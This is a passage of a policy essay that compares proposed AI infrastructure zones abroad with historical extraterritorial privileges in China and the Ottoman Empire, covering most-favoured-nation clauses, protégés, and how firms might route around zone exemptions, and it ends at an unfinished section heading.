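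Washington is now divided over building AI infrastructure abroad. The State Department has been looking for allied countries to host AI factories and infrastructure, while the president has threatened companies that build data centres abroad. The dispute began with Google's €13 billion project in Finland. On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote on social media that he was "not happy" that Google had chosen Finland because American permits seemed too difficult, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said he was not very worried, according to Suopanki's *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (2026).

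Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November. Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reports that he first said companies would not be allowed to build data centres in other countries, then that they could but would have to pay "a tremendous tax". He said he had not yet told his officials. His reason, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), was that "China will take all of them".

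*Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but that none of its releases that day set out a policy. No order or tax bill appears to have followed by early December. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, which Democrats will control from January. It would also affect existing businesses. Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty already run data centres abroad, often to be near their customers.

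By the Carnegie figures, if a company could open a 100-megawatt site a year sooner abroad than at home, and the sites were otherwise equal, the tax would have to reach roughly $543 million over the site's life to change its choice. Local opposition could make such a delay at home more likely. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that as American voters turn against data centres, companies may look for more pliant hosts in Latin America. Trump responded to the opposition by urging American communities to accept the sites and make the developers pay.

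Phillips-Robins and colleagues start from the same rivalry with China but reach the opposite conclusion, in favour of building with partners. They argue that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, but that democracies together have the land, electricity, capital and supply chains. They also argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so an AI race led by them would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. They propose that allies speed up each other's projects and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. *The Answer to America’s Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026), published ten days after Trump's threat, also recommends global partnerships, along with an effort to rebuild trust in AI at home.

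The proposal for common reporting standards matters most for AI zones, because it would let allies build quickly in each other's countries without exempting anyone from reporting accidents to the authorities. But Washington has not been asking for this. Its requests at New Clark City concerned American law and immunity, and Pax Silica admits countries such as the Emirates that would not belong to a coalition of democracies. The Emirates also rank above nearly every democracy in Carnegie's own list, so the paper's coalition would exclude a country where companies have good reason to build.

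A tax on foreign data centres would weaken American demand for zones, though perhaps not at New Clark City. On the day Trump threatened the tax, Marcos said the Philippine hub would contain no data centres, in which case the tax would not affect it. Helberg wanted protection from political change in both countries, but neither the Philippines nor any other host can protect an American company from a US president's decisions, such as the threatened tax.

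## How a privilege given to one power spread to the others

When a host exempts one country's merchants from its law, other countries soon want the same. The most-favoured-nation clause often let them get it without a new negotiation in China and, less reliably, in the Ottoman Empire. American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality China* describes this clause and foreign jurisdiction as the two central provisions of China's treaty system.

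The clause takes two treaties to work. In one, the host promises Britain, say, any better treatment it later gives to another state. In the other, it grants France something new. Britain then has the new privilege too, without having paid anything for it. If every power holds such a promise, each can claim everything the host has granted to any of them:

$$R = P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots \cup P_n$$

Here $P_1$ is what the host granted to the first power by name, $P_2$ is what it granted to the second, and $R$ is what each power can claim.

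### The Chinese treaties of 1843 and 1844

Britain wanted the clause to protect what it had won. Although its foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, said in 1841, "We seek no exclusive advantages," the British feared that other countries would negotiate better terms in China after Britain had fought a war to open it (Nield, 2015, *China's Foreign Places*).

Britain and China signed a supplementary treaty on 8 October 1843. Under Article VIII, if the emperor granted "additional privileges or immunities" to other foreigners, British subjects would receive them too. The text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Supplementary Treaty Signed at the Bogue* mildly limits this by adding that "demands or requests are not on this plea to be unnecessarily brought forward". The first extension of privileges was the emperor's own choice, since the same article records that he had already opened the new ports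 to every country that traded at Canton, on the same terms as the English.

The rule on jurisdiction was in the trade regulations attached to the treaty. *Foreign Rights and Interests in China* (Willoughby, 1927) quotes the thirteenth regulation, under which Britain would make the laws for punishing English criminals and its consul would enforce them. If the consul could not settle a quarrel between a Briton and a Chinese person, he was to ask a Chinese official to help him decide it.

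The United States got a fuller version the following year. "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Wang-Hea* gives the text signed at Wangxia on 3 July 1844, which spread the subject over several articles:

- Only an American consul or other authorised American official could try an American for a crime in China, and only under American law (Article XXI).
- Officials of both countries would jointly decide disputes between Americans and Chinese that could not be settled amicably (Article XXIV).
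- American authorities would decide disputes between Americans. Disputes between Americans and other foreigners would follow the treaties between their governments, "without interference on the part of China" (Article XXV).

Article II of the 1844 treaty between the United States and China promised Americans "complete, equal, and impartial participation" in anything China later conceded to another nation. France signed its own treaty on 24 October 1844 and, according to Willoughby, received substantially the same right of jurisdiction. Britain could then use the similar clause in its 1843 treaty to claim any privileges the Americans and French had added.

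The American treaty allowed the two governments to discuss small changes to its commercial parts after twelve years, in 1856. The British treaties had no such provision, but Nield reports that Britain claimed the American one through the most-favoured-nation clause and began preparing for a revision in 1854. The Chinese negotiators did not want to open the country further, and the dispute was one of the causes of the Second Opium War.

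China could not use the clause to impose one power's obligations on another. Article XL of the French treaty of 1858, reprinted in *Directory and Chronicle 1886*, a yearbook for foreign businesses in Asia, gave French subjects every right that China had given or would give to other powers, and ruled out any obligation that the treaty itself did not state. If China gave Russia a privilege in return for a promise, France could claim the privilege without being bound by the promise. Alcock's unratified agreement of 1869 would have ended this for Britain by requiring it to honour any conditions attached to a privilege it claimed through the clause.

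By the end of the century, a victory by one power could benefit the others. Japan defeated China in 1895 and won the right to open factories in the treaty ports. British, American and German companies could then open factories there too.

### Eighteen powers

Willoughby lists fifteen states with extraterritorial rights in China at the end of 1926. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Belgium had lost theirs over the previous decade, and Switzerland had gained its rights only in 1918. That makes eighteen states in mid-1917, probably the peak. Nield's figure of more than twenty includes every country that had a treaty with China at some time, such as Peru and the Congo Free State.

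The number of places open to foreign trade grew faster. Nield counts 16 in 1858, 58 by the turn of the century and about twice that before the system ended in 1943. Under the clause, a port that opened for one power was open to the others, but this does not explain why there were so many ports. China itself opened dozens of the cities on Nield's list, mostly between 1898 and 1917. Some of these openings were not free choices, since a 1903 treaty with Japan required China to open ports "voluntarily".

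The powers did not all end up with the same jurisdictional rights. Willoughby quotes the political scientist Harold Quigley, who sorted them into groups. Britain and the United States could send an official, called an assessor, to watch cases their citizens brought in Chinese courts. Brazil, Mexico and Japan had no such right under their treaties, and Quigley inferred that they did not think the most-favoured-nation clause gave it to them.

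China's treaties with Chile and Bolivia raised the question of whether a most-favoured-nation clause alone could create foreign jurisdiction. The 1915 treaty with Chile promised most-favoured-nation treatment but did not mention consular courts. When Chile's honorary consul in Shanghai tried to take over the case of a Chinese man who claimed Chilean citizenship, China refused and the other foreign diplomats did not support the consul. The 1919 treaty with Bolivia contained a similar promise, but the two governments also exchanged notes in which Bolivia gave up any claim to extraterritorial rights. Chinese officials evidently thought the clause was dangerous enough to need a written waiver.

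### The Ottoman clause

The 1675 version of the English capitulations gave English merchants the privileges of the French, the Venetians and other friendly nations. Under the even looser terms of the American treaty of 1830, American consuls would punish Americans according to "the usage observed towards other Franks", meaning western Europeans, so the extent of the privilege depended on what other consuls were already doing.

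*Investor's Quest for Judicial Security* emphasises that the Ottoman clauses were one-sided and far-reaching in practice. An English merchant in Izmir could claim privileges the sultan had given the French, but an Ottoman merchant in London had no matching claim.

Customs privileges spread less smoothly than that account might suggest. France, an important ally of the sultan, waited more than seventy years for the 3% duty that the English already had. In that period, equal treatment seems to have depended at least as much on an ambassador's bargaining power as on the wording of the grants.

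### Why nobody wanted to leave first

The most-favoured-nation clause also made the privileges harder to end. If Denmark had given up its consular courts in China but kept the clause, it could have claimed the courts back for as long as France still had its own. Merchants also did not want to lose a protection that their competitors kept, which gave each power a commercial reason to wait for the others. In a 1908 treaty, Sweden promised to give up its rights once all the other treaty powers had agreed to give up theirs.

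China dealt with the first problem in the treaties it signed twenty years later. *The Sino-Belgian Treaty* (1928) put each country's nationals under the other's laws and courts. It limited the promise of equal treatment to customs and related matters, so Belgium could not use that promise to recover consular courts. The Italian treaty, reprinted in *Directory and Chronicle 1934* (1934), did the same. Denmark accepted Chinese jurisdiction in nearly identical words that December, in a text reprinted in *Directory and Chronicle 1940* (1940).

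The second problem remained. Notes attached to the 1928 treaties put off the change until at least 1930. If China and the other government had not agreed on detailed arrangements by then, the change would wait until other powers had given up their rights too. China then tried to use these promises to persuade the United States. In a note reprinted in *Directory and Chronicle 1938* (1938), it asked Washington to "act in unison with those Powers" and so remove the difficulties China might otherwise face in extending its jurisdiction to all foreigners.

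A simple calculation shows how much a condition like Sweden's could matter. Suppose that 18 powers each have a 90% chance of agreeing to leave, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them agree is:

$$0.9^{18} \approx 0.15$$

A host that needs all 18 governments to agree would fail about 85% of the time, even if each were about 90% likely to agree. To have an even chance of success, each government would need to be about 96% likely to agree.

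The powers influenced one another's decisions. Their diplomats in Beijing met regularly and read the same reports on Chinese courts, and the smaller powers watched Britain and the United States. If all 18 moved together, the chance of success could be as high as 90%. But if each waited for another to go first, it could be zero, even if all were willing. Britain and the United States broke the deadlock by acting together, signing away their rights on the same day in 1943.

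Many of the governments China had to persuade had little at stake. According to Chinese customs figures cited by Willoughby, about 254,000 foreigners in China had extraterritorial privileges in 1925. About 98% came from five countries, and the great majority were Japanese. The other powers together had about 4,000 people there, yet a condition requiring every power's agreement gave each of their governments a veto.

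A privilege borrowed through a most-favoured-nation clause ends when the last state with an original grant gives it up, so a host should concentrate on the states with original grants and may not need to persuade every power. The United States defended its consular courts in Morocco partly by pointing to privileges in old British and Spanish treaties, which Britain and Spain had since given up. In 1952 the International Court of Justice decided that the United States could no longer claim those privileges through its most-favoured-nation clause, though it kept the narrower jurisdiction in its own treaty.

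### The clause in modern treaties

Most investment treaties still contain a most-favoured-nation clause. Typically, the host promises to treat investors from the other country no worse than investors from any third state "in like circumstances".

Emilio Maffezini, an Argentine who had invested in a Spanish chemical company, used a most-favoured-nation clause to get around a waiting period. The treaty between Argentina and Spain required investors to spend up to 18 months in the local courts before going to arbitration, while Spain's treaty with Chile required only six months of negotiation. In January 2000 an arbitration tribunal allowed him to use the Chilean terms. Britain had done something similar in 1854, when it borrowed the American revision date.

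The tribunal in *Maffezini v. Spain* set limits on the most-favoured-nation clause. An investor could not use it to escape conditions that the two states had treated as basic policy, such as a final choice between local courts and arbitration. The tribunal in *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005) was stricter, holding that the clause does not bring in another treaty's arbitration rules unless the states clearly meant it to. Later tribunals have disagreed about which approach is right.

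Governments have responded by rewriting the clause. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, excludes international dispute procedures from it. The EU's agreement with Canada goes further by providing that a promise in another treaty does not by itself count as "treatment", so an investor has to point to something the host has done. India left the clause out of its model investment treaty after an Australian company used one to claim the benefit of a promise of effective courts in India's treaty with Kuwait. But many older treaties with broadly worded clauses are still in force.

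For trade in services, the main clause is Article II of the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services, or GATS. A member that gives an advantage to service companies from one country must immediately give it to similar companies from every other member. The rule has exceptions for national security, for advantages that a member listed when it joined, and for trade agreements that cover a substantial range of services. In December 2025 the United States argued at the WTO that the principle no longer suited the times. Maciel reports that new international rules on data are developing mainly outside the organisation.

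Washington has nevertheless used the most-favoured-nation idea in its own recent deals. In November 2025 it said it intended to give South Korea tariff terms on chips at least as good as those in any future deal covering at least as much chip trade as South Korea's. Its agreement with Malaysia a month earlier was closer to the opposite, because Malaysia promised to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would endanger essential American interests. The Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, which removed much of the pressure behind the Malaysian deal but not the legal basis for chip tariffs. Neither deal gives a third country any right to the terms of an AI zone.

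| Clause | Who can use it | Main limits | What a successful claim brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese treaties of 1843–44 | The foreign power | Very few | The privilege itself |
| Investment treaties | Usually the investor | Like circumstances; newer treaties often exclude arbitration rules | Usually money |
| GATS Article II | A WTO member government | Security, listed exemptions, broad trade agreements | A change in the host's rules, or permission to retaliate |
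| American promise to South Korea, 2025 | South Korea | Chip tariffs only; a statement of intent | A lower tariff |

### Could a third country's company claim a zone's terms?

Suppose the Philippines exempted American tenants at New Clark City from a law on reporting AI accidents. A Singaporean company with an automated factory elsewhere on Luzon could argue that it was entitled to the same exemption, because the investment agreement among South-East Asian countries covers manufacturing and includes a most-favoured-nation clause.

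The Philippines could reply that a factory outside the zone is not in like circumstances, because the zone has its own infrastructure and supervision. That defence would be much weaker if the Singaporean company had a plot inside the zone and only its American neighbour was exempt. If the exemption covered every tenant regardless of nationality, the company would have no complaint under the clause, but it could get the exemption without the clause by renting a plot.

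A company might not gain much by winning, because a tribunal would normally compensate it for its losses, and filing accident reports costs very little. An exemption from factory shutdown orders would be worth more, so it would be more likely to attract such claims.

A data centre would more likely fall under the GATS. If the Philippines favoured American data centre companies over a Japanese one, the Japanese company could not sue under that agreement, but its government could. The WTO has not had a working appeals body since December 2019, so many losing governments can stall by appealing. Japan and the Philippines have both joined a substitute appeals arrangement, so the Philippines could not stall Japan this way. If it lost, it could either extend the exemption to the Japanese company or withdraw it from the Americans. Extending it might be easier if the Philippines had bound itself to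 the United States to keep the exemption.

When France claimed Britain's privileges in China, French consuls applied French law there. But a Japanese company that won an exemption from Philippine reporting rules in this way would not bring a Japanese inspector with it. The clause could therefore spread the exemption without the law meant to replace the local rules, leaving a gap that the original arrangement did not have.

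The clause is also less likely to be the main way zones spread between countries, because it binds only the host that signed it. An agreement between Washington and Manila would not oblige Israel to offer the same terms.

### Copying without a clause

China's coastal leases of 1898 show how quickly a privilege can spread by imitation. Germany leased Kiaochow Bay on 6 March. Russia leased Port Arthur three weeks later, France leased Kwangchowwan in April, and Britain took Weihaiwei in May and land next to Hong Kong in June. The most-favoured-nation clause was of little use here because China could not lease the same bay to both Germany and France, so each power demanded its own territory. Italy tried to get a lease in 1899 and failed, because it had no automatic right to one and could not force China to agree.

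The Philippine and Israeli projects look like copies in this sense, since they share a 4,000-acre format. Most likely, American officials proposed the same design to both governments. Some terms differ, particularly on law and immunity, which suggests that each host could still negotiate.

A host can also invite copying by leaving room for any country it approves, as Bahrain's law and the Saudi draft do. A second guest country could then ask for the first one's terms without having to prove it was entitled to them, and a host that wanted to fill its data centres would have good reason to agree.

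Competition between hosts could spread exemptions even if no foreign government asked for them. Suppose two similar countries want a project worth $100 million to whichever of them gets it. A host that wins after waiving a safety rule can expect $20 million of harm from accidents. The company prefers a host that waives the rule and tosses a coin if both make the same offer. The first host's expected gain is then:

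| | Other host keeps the rule | Other host waives it |
|---|---|---|
| First host keeps the rule | $50m | $0 |
| First host waives it | $80m | $40m |

Each host gains by waiving the rule, whatever the other does. Both therefore waive it and expect $40 million each, when they could have expected $50 million each if both had kept it. These figures include only harm inside the host country. If an accident also caused damage abroad, the total loss would be larger, but the host's incentive would be the same.

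This example may overstate how much the company cares about avoiding a reporting rule, since a host that offered quick permits could probably keep the rule and still win the project. Competition is more likely to weaken rules that slow construction or let officials shut down the machines. Two hosts could also prevent this by agreeing on a minimum standard.

Similar zones in several countries would not by themselves show whether they had spread through law or imitation. A legal claim should leave a record, such as a diplomatic note citing a treaty article, and should work for a weak state as well as a strong one. Copying should produce new negotiations and uneven terms, with some governments turned away as Italy was. A right borrowed through a treaty clause should end when the original privilege ends, as the American claims in Morocco did, while a copied zone would continue under its own agreement.

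The most useful evidence on New Clark City would be the draft agreement, which the Philippine government has not published. If it promises the United States any better terms that the Philippines later gives another country, a generous deal with Japan or South Korea would automatically improve the American one. The Philippines could limit the damage by confining such a promise to rent and taxes, much as China confined its promise to customs in 1928.

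## How privileges reached people and businesses they were not written for

The privileges also spread inside the host countries, to local people and firms that the original grants did not cover. In the Ottoman Empire this began with dragomans, the local interpreters that European consuls needed, who were usually Christian or Jewish subjects of the sultan. The sultan issued each dragoman a berat, a certificate of appointment that gave him access to the Imperial Council and exempted him from the poll tax and some other levies. Each berat also covered the dragoman's sons and two servants.

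At first, berat holders worked for the consulates. According to Artunç and Saleh's *The Demand for Extraterritoriality* (2023), European governments later replaced these employees with their own nationals, and ambassadors and consuls began selling berats to local merchants. A merchant in Aleppo could then hold the title of official interpreter without doing the job. Sonyel's *The Protégé System in the Ottoman Empire and Its Abuses* reports that the French traveller Volney put the price of a berat at 5,000 to 6,000 livres in 1785.

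A person who bought foreign protection became a protégé. Anyone suing a protégé normally had to go to the protecting consul, but protégés were still the sultan's subjects, so they could turn to an Ottoman court when that suited them. Ships changed status in a similar way. In 1806 the British embassy reported many Greek-built vessels, with Greek captains and crews, sailing under the Russian flag.

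### What the buyers were paying for

Kuran (2004), in *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities*, argues that Christians and Jews drew ahead of Muslims in the nineteenth century because they could choose their law. Until the late eighteenth century they mostly chose Islamic law for business. Then western European law developed better ways to organise companies, raise money and settle disputes. Christians and Jews could use that law by becoming protégés, people under foreign protection, but Muslims in principle could not.

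*The Price of Legal Institutions* (Artunç, 2015) collected eighteenth-century prices of British and French berats from primary sources to find out what buyers valued. The prices were high, and French berats cost more than British ones. Some merchants held several berats at once and switched courts strategically. A 2013 draft of the study calculated that the future tax savings were worth much less than the price, so buyers were probably paying mainly for legal options. The draft also took the higher French price as a sign that merchants preferred French law. That inference is doubtful, because merchants might have paid extra for the French ambassador's greater influence in Istanbul.

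Access to an extra court helps the person who has it but creates risk for those who deal with them. If a merchant with British and French berats wants to borrow from a trader who has neither, the trader cannot tell which court would hear a dispute, and may lend less or refuse. *Cihan Artunç is studying legal pluralism in the Ottoman Empire* (Marginal Revolution, 2014) reprints an abstract describing a model of this problem. The model predicts that there will be too little investment and that people with access to fewer courts will leave the market. This fits the finding that berat holders had pushed other groups out of trade with Europe by the early 1800s.

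Egypt, then an autonomous part of the empire, offers a test of Kuran's explanation. If European law was the attraction, many local non-Muslims, especially those in trade and finance, should have sought protection and favoured the countries with the best commercial law. Using the censuses of 1848 and 1868, Artunç and Saleh found only 600 to 1,000 protégés in the whole country. They made up 7% of the local non-Muslims in Cairo and Alexandria in 1848 and 8% in 1868. Protégés also did not turn in large numbers to the countries that had made it easier to form companies.

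Contact with Europeans mattered more. In the sample, the chance of being a protégé was about 3%. It doubled when the European share of a man's occupation rose by one standard deviation, and increased by 75% when the European share of his neighbours rose by one standard deviation. The study's explanation is that Egypt had more than fifteen consular jurisdictions, and a merchant could come under the same law as a trading partner by taking the protection of that partner's consul.

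When the Suez Canal Company tried to take action against an organisation on its property in Port Said, the organisation kept replacing its representative with someone of another nationality. The case got stuck among several consulates, and the company gave up.

The Egyptian evidence counts against the idea that people sought protection in large numbers to get better law, but Kuran's explanation may still hold for some merchants. The censuses do not record contracts, and people might have learned about the advantages of European courts from European neighbours. Egypt had also opened merchant courts in the mid-1840s that applied French law to anyone, which gave people less reason to buy protection. Kuran's claim has a different weakness for the eighteenth century, when consuls often decided commercial cases by merchants' custom rather than their own countries' law.

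### How many protégés were there?

Van den Boogert, drawing on Ottoman, British and Dutch archives, disputes older accounts of protection as an uncontrollable racket. An Ottoman survey of 1793 found 247 holders of protection certificates (berats) under nine European states, not counting Russia's. France had the most, with 50. Even with two servants each, they would total only 741 people, plus the dragomans' sons. The Ottoman government issued the berats and repeatedly intervened to reduce their number, so van den Boogert rejects the idea that protection was an instrument of European imperialism.

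In the same year, according to Sonyel, the governor of Aleppo complained that his city alone had about 1,500 consular interpreters, all of them trading and paying no tax. Investigators from Istanbul took away the berats, "real or fictitious", of all but six. The governor probably included people with forged or borrowed papers, and he had reason to exaggerate because he was losing their taxes. If the report of the crackdown is right, it also supports van den Boogert, since Istanbul could still enforce the limits.

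A few hundred people could still do a lot of damage to their competitors if they were the richest merchants in the empire. The low count is good evidence against a mass desertion by the sultan's subjects, but we can learn little from it about who controlled trade.

The nineteenth-century figures are much harder to reconcile. Consuls increasingly used letters of protection, which they could issue without Ottoman approval, and sold some to shopkeepers, bakers and butchers. They also handed out passports. The British judge Edmund Hornby wrote that the number of "Ionians" to whom Britain had given passports exceeded the population of the Ionian Islands, then under British protection, by many thousands. *Ambiguities of Sovereignty* attributes the growth in foreign subjects in Izmir both to immigration and to Ottoman subjects taking foreign protection.

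| Date | Place | Number | Who the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1793 | Whole empire | 247 | Berat holders of nine European states, excluding Russia |
| 1793 | Aleppo | About 1,500 | Consular interpreters, according to the governor |
| 1848–68 | Egypt | 600–1,000 | Local non-Muslim protégés |
| 1860 | Istanbul | About 50,000 | Ottoman subjects with foreign status, by an American estimate |
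| Late 1880s | Izmir | About 50,000 | All foreign subjects, including immigrants |

Some of these differences arise because the sources count different people. The Egyptian count leaves out protégés with names such as Musa or Youssef, who could have been either local or European. The American estimate for Istanbul includes everyone with foreign national status, however they got it. Van den Boogert's low figures are convincing for the eighteenth century, when the Ottoman chancery kept the register. Once consuls could create protégés themselves, the host government no longer had a reliable list of them or a limit on their number.

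### The sultan competes for his own subjects

In 1802 the Ottoman government began selling its own berats to non-Muslim merchants who traded with Europe. These "Europe merchants" got lower customs duties, a special tribunal in Istanbul and protection against officials seizing their estates when they died. The scheme kept merchants under Ottoman jurisdiction by giving them much of what the embassies sold. A similar class for Muslims followed. The number of Europe merchants grew from 153 in 1815 to 522 in 1836. Artunç and Saleh judge that the scheme had some success in attracting rich non-Muslims but did not stop European protection from spreading.

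The government also tried to enforce the original terms. In January 1806 it told the embassies that protégés must obey the conditions of their berats, including where they lived. The British ambassador, Charles Arbuthnot, admitted in a dispatch that the Ottomans were, strictly speaking, in the right. But when the government cancelled Russian protection for its Greek subjects, Arbuthnot warned that a war with Russia would also mean war with Britain. The government backed down, and Russia offered to count Greeks as Russian only after three years' residence. European states agreed to stop selling berats, but their consuls kept issuing letters of protection.

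In 1863 the Ottomans tried to abolish the hybrid status of protégés. According to Hanley's *What Ottoman Nationality Was and Was Not* (2016), embassies, consulates and religious institutions could still protect a limited number of employees, but every other protégé had to become a full foreign subject or accept Ottoman jurisdiction. Anyone who could get a foreign passport could therefore still avoid Ottoman jurisdiction.

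The nationality law of 1869 made this harder. Its ninth article presumed that everyone living in the empire was Ottoman, so anyone claiming the privilege had to prove otherwise. The government could also refuse to let an Ottoman subject change nationality. In July it set up a permanent commission to examine doubtful claims. The commission's regulation, which the American diplomat Cox later sent to Washington, required it to meet at least once a week.

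Disputes continued, including one in *Extraterritoriality and Legal Belonging in the Nineteenth-Century Mediterranean* (2021) in which the relatives of a dead man named Zédéan told Ottoman officials that he had never been Greek and asked them to seize his estate. The foreign minister, Aali Pacha, refused to accept that an Ottoman could naturalise after a short stay abroad and come home exempt from Ottoman courts. The 1869 law also classified Central Asians as foreigners. Muslims from places such as Bukhara and Afghanistan could then seek European protection, and *The Protection Question* (2016) describes how the Ottoman foreign ministry fought their claims.

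### A Chinese ship with a British register

Hong Kong's colonial government let Chinese residents who leased land there register their ships as British. One such ship, the *Arrow*, had a Chinese owner, a Chinese crew and a young captain from Belfast. On 8 October 1856 Chinese officials boarded it at Canton and arrested twelve of the crew on suspicion of piracy. The British consul demanded their return and an apology, arguing that the ship was British.

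The ship's registration had expired eleven days earlier. The governor of Hong Kong, John Bowring, knew this but pressed the claim anyway, arguing that the Chinese officials had not known. British warships attacked Canton, and the incident was the immediate cause of the Second Opium War. A local businessman had acquired a foreign legal status by registering a ship, and the Chinese government could not safely test whether that status was valid.

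### Companies that choose a nationality

Modern companies can change nationality more easily than a merchant could, because they can set up a subsidiary in days. *Investor's Quest for Judicial Security* compares the protégé system with "nationality shopping" by investors who want the protection of a particular treaty.

The closest modern case to an Ottoman protégé may be Tokios Tokelės, a Lithuanian publishing company that sued Ukraine under the two countries' investment treaty. Ukrainians owned 99% of it. In 2004 an arbitration tribunal allowed the case to go ahead, because the treaty defined a company's nationality only by where it was established. The tribunal's president dissented and resigned, arguing that such treaties should not protect a country's own citizens against their government.

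Many newer treaties contain a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets a host country refuse protection to a shell company. Under the clause in the investment agreement among South-East Asian countries, for example, the Philippines could refuse protection to a Singaporean company if an investor from outside the region owned or controlled it and the company had no substantive business operations in Singapore. Both conditions must hold, so a company that did real work from an office in Singapore would normally keep its protection.

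El Salvador used such a clause against Pac Rim Cayman, a subsidiary of a Canadian mining company. The subsidiary had moved its registration from the Cayman Islands to Nevada, then sued under a trade agreement between the United States and Central America. In 2012 the tribunal accepted El Salvador's denial of benefits, finding that the company had no substantial business in the United States. But it let the case continue under El Salvador's own investment law, which offered arbitration to foreign investors without that restriction. El Salvador won on the merits four years later. A host that restricts who can sue under its treaties therefore also has to check whether its domestic laws let the same companies sue.

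The timing of a reorganisation also matters. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. A tribunal rejected the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights, because the dispute was foreseeable when the company reorganised. A company that had reorganised years earlier would have had a better chance.

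These cases concern the right to sue a state, but an AI zone could have the same loophole. If only American companies qualified for an exemption, a foreign developer could qualify by setting up a subsidiary in Delaware. Under Bahrain's cloud law or in a Saudi virtual hub, where the customer's home law governs its data, a developer could sign the contract through a company in whichever approved country had the weakest AI rules. An ownership test based on the ultimate parent company would prevent this, provided someone checked which company that was.

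### One developer, five attempts

Suppose a host country exempts approved American tenants, and all computing done in their data centres, from its law on testing AI models and reporting accidents. A developer from a third country with no AI law wants to train a model in one of those data centres.

1. The developer applies for a plot. The zone's tenant list stops it, because the host has approved only American companies.
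2. It applies again through a new Delaware subsidiary. An ownership test would stop this, but a rule that asked only where the applicant was incorporated would not.
3. It rents computing power from an approved American cloud company. A ban on subletting might not cover the deal, since the developer gets time on the machines and no floor space. To stop it, the host would need to restrict the tenant's customers.
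4. If the cloud company refuses, the developer buys the same capacity through a reseller. An identity check would catch this only if the reseller had to disclose its customer.
5. Its engineers log in from home and start training. The American rule on remote chip use might stop them if their parent company were Chinese, but not if it were, say, Chilean or Kenyan.

The third attempt would probably succeed, and the developer might not be trying to escape the host's law. Cloud companies rent out computers, and the developer may simply want chips it cannot get at home. Egypt's protégés seem to have sought protection mostly because of whom they did business with, and an exemption for AI could similarly reach foreign developers through their ordinary business with cloud companies.

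Because the exemption covers "all computing" in the data centre, the customer gets it without applying, much as a consul's letter could create a protégé whom the Ottoman government had never approved. If the exemption covered only the approved tenant's own work, the host's law could still apply to the customer.

A consul could usually hear a claim against an Ottoman protégé, whereas the developer in this example might answer to nobody. Its home country has no AI law, and California would struggle to enforce the duties in its law against a developer with no ties to the state. Those duties would not apply to the American cloud company, because it did not train the model.

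Customer identity checks could reduce the problem. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal also covered the companies' foreign resellers. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later. With such checks, an operator would know who was renting the machines, but the host would learn this only if the zone agreement gave it access to the records.

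It is not yet clear who would control the tenant list at New Clark City, but the United States, as main tenant, might choose the companies that rent from it. If the framework granted exemptions to every subtenant, the United States could then decide who received them, as the consuls did with letters of protection. The Philippines could prevent this by keeping a veto over each subtenant and naming the activities that each exemption covers.

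### Would remote use spread an exemption faster?

A merchant had to find a consul willing to sell protection, agree a price and register. Consuls had some reason to refuse, because each new protégé could bring them more lawsuits to judge. A cloud company can accept thousands of customers in a day and has little reason to turn away any who pay. An exemption that covered customers could therefore spread much faster than Ottoman protection did for small jobs, such as adapting an existing model or running it as an automated assistant.

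Training a leading model is different, because it takes a large share of a data centre. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. To reach California's frontier threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400 \times 90} \approx 32{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

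A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could handle only three such runs at a time. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but an operator would still notice a customer that wanted so much of its capacity for three months. The two companies would probably negotiate a contract first, giving the host time to review it. Remote use therefore makes it easier for a foreign developer to reach the zone, but large training runs could not multiply without the operator noticing.

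The operator can also cut a customer off in minutes, while Ottoman officials spent decades arguing over people's nationality. This speed helps the host only if it can order the operator to act, so a zone agreement that exempted the operator from such orders would remove the host's quickest remedy.

The host could ask to approve in advance any customer renting more than, say, 5,000 H100s or equivalent chips, and leave smaller customers to the operator's identity checks. At the same 40% efficiency, 5,000 H100s would pass Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations in about two months. A developer could split its work among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, so the host would have to count customers with the same owner as one.

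## Why the old exemptions lasted and how they ended

In 1856 the Ottoman government asked the European powers to end the capitulations. Its delegate at the Congress of Paris, Ali Pasha, complained that they had created "a multiplicity of governments in the Government". He said that consuls favoured their own people, were too slow to reach verdicts and often failed to enforce them. The other delegates agreed that the system needed revision and promised a conference in Constantinople. *The Capitular Regime in the Contemporary Age and Its Abolition* (Cassano, 2022) reports that the conference was never called. The capitulations lasted another 67 years.

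### "Now and for ever"

Until 1740, the French capitulations lapsed unless each new sultan confirmed them. That year, Mahmud I gave his promise on behalf of his successors too, so from then on the privileges continued without confirmation.

Britain got equally firm wording a century later. According to Todd's *Beneath Sovereignty* (2018), the 1809 treaty that ended a short war between Britain and the empire only restored the capitulations on their prewar terms. The commercial treaty of 1838 confirmed British rights "now and for ever", and France secured a similar change two months later.

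In January 1871 the Ottoman government signed a declaration that no state could free itself from a treaty without the other parties' consent. It had good reason to, because Russia had just repudiated a ban on keeping a fleet in the Black Sea. But the powers could now hold the Ottomans to the same principle. When the Ottoman foreign ministry tried to abolish the capitulations by circular in 1881, every embassy replied that the sultan could not annul a treaty alone.

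### Taxes that needed foreign consent

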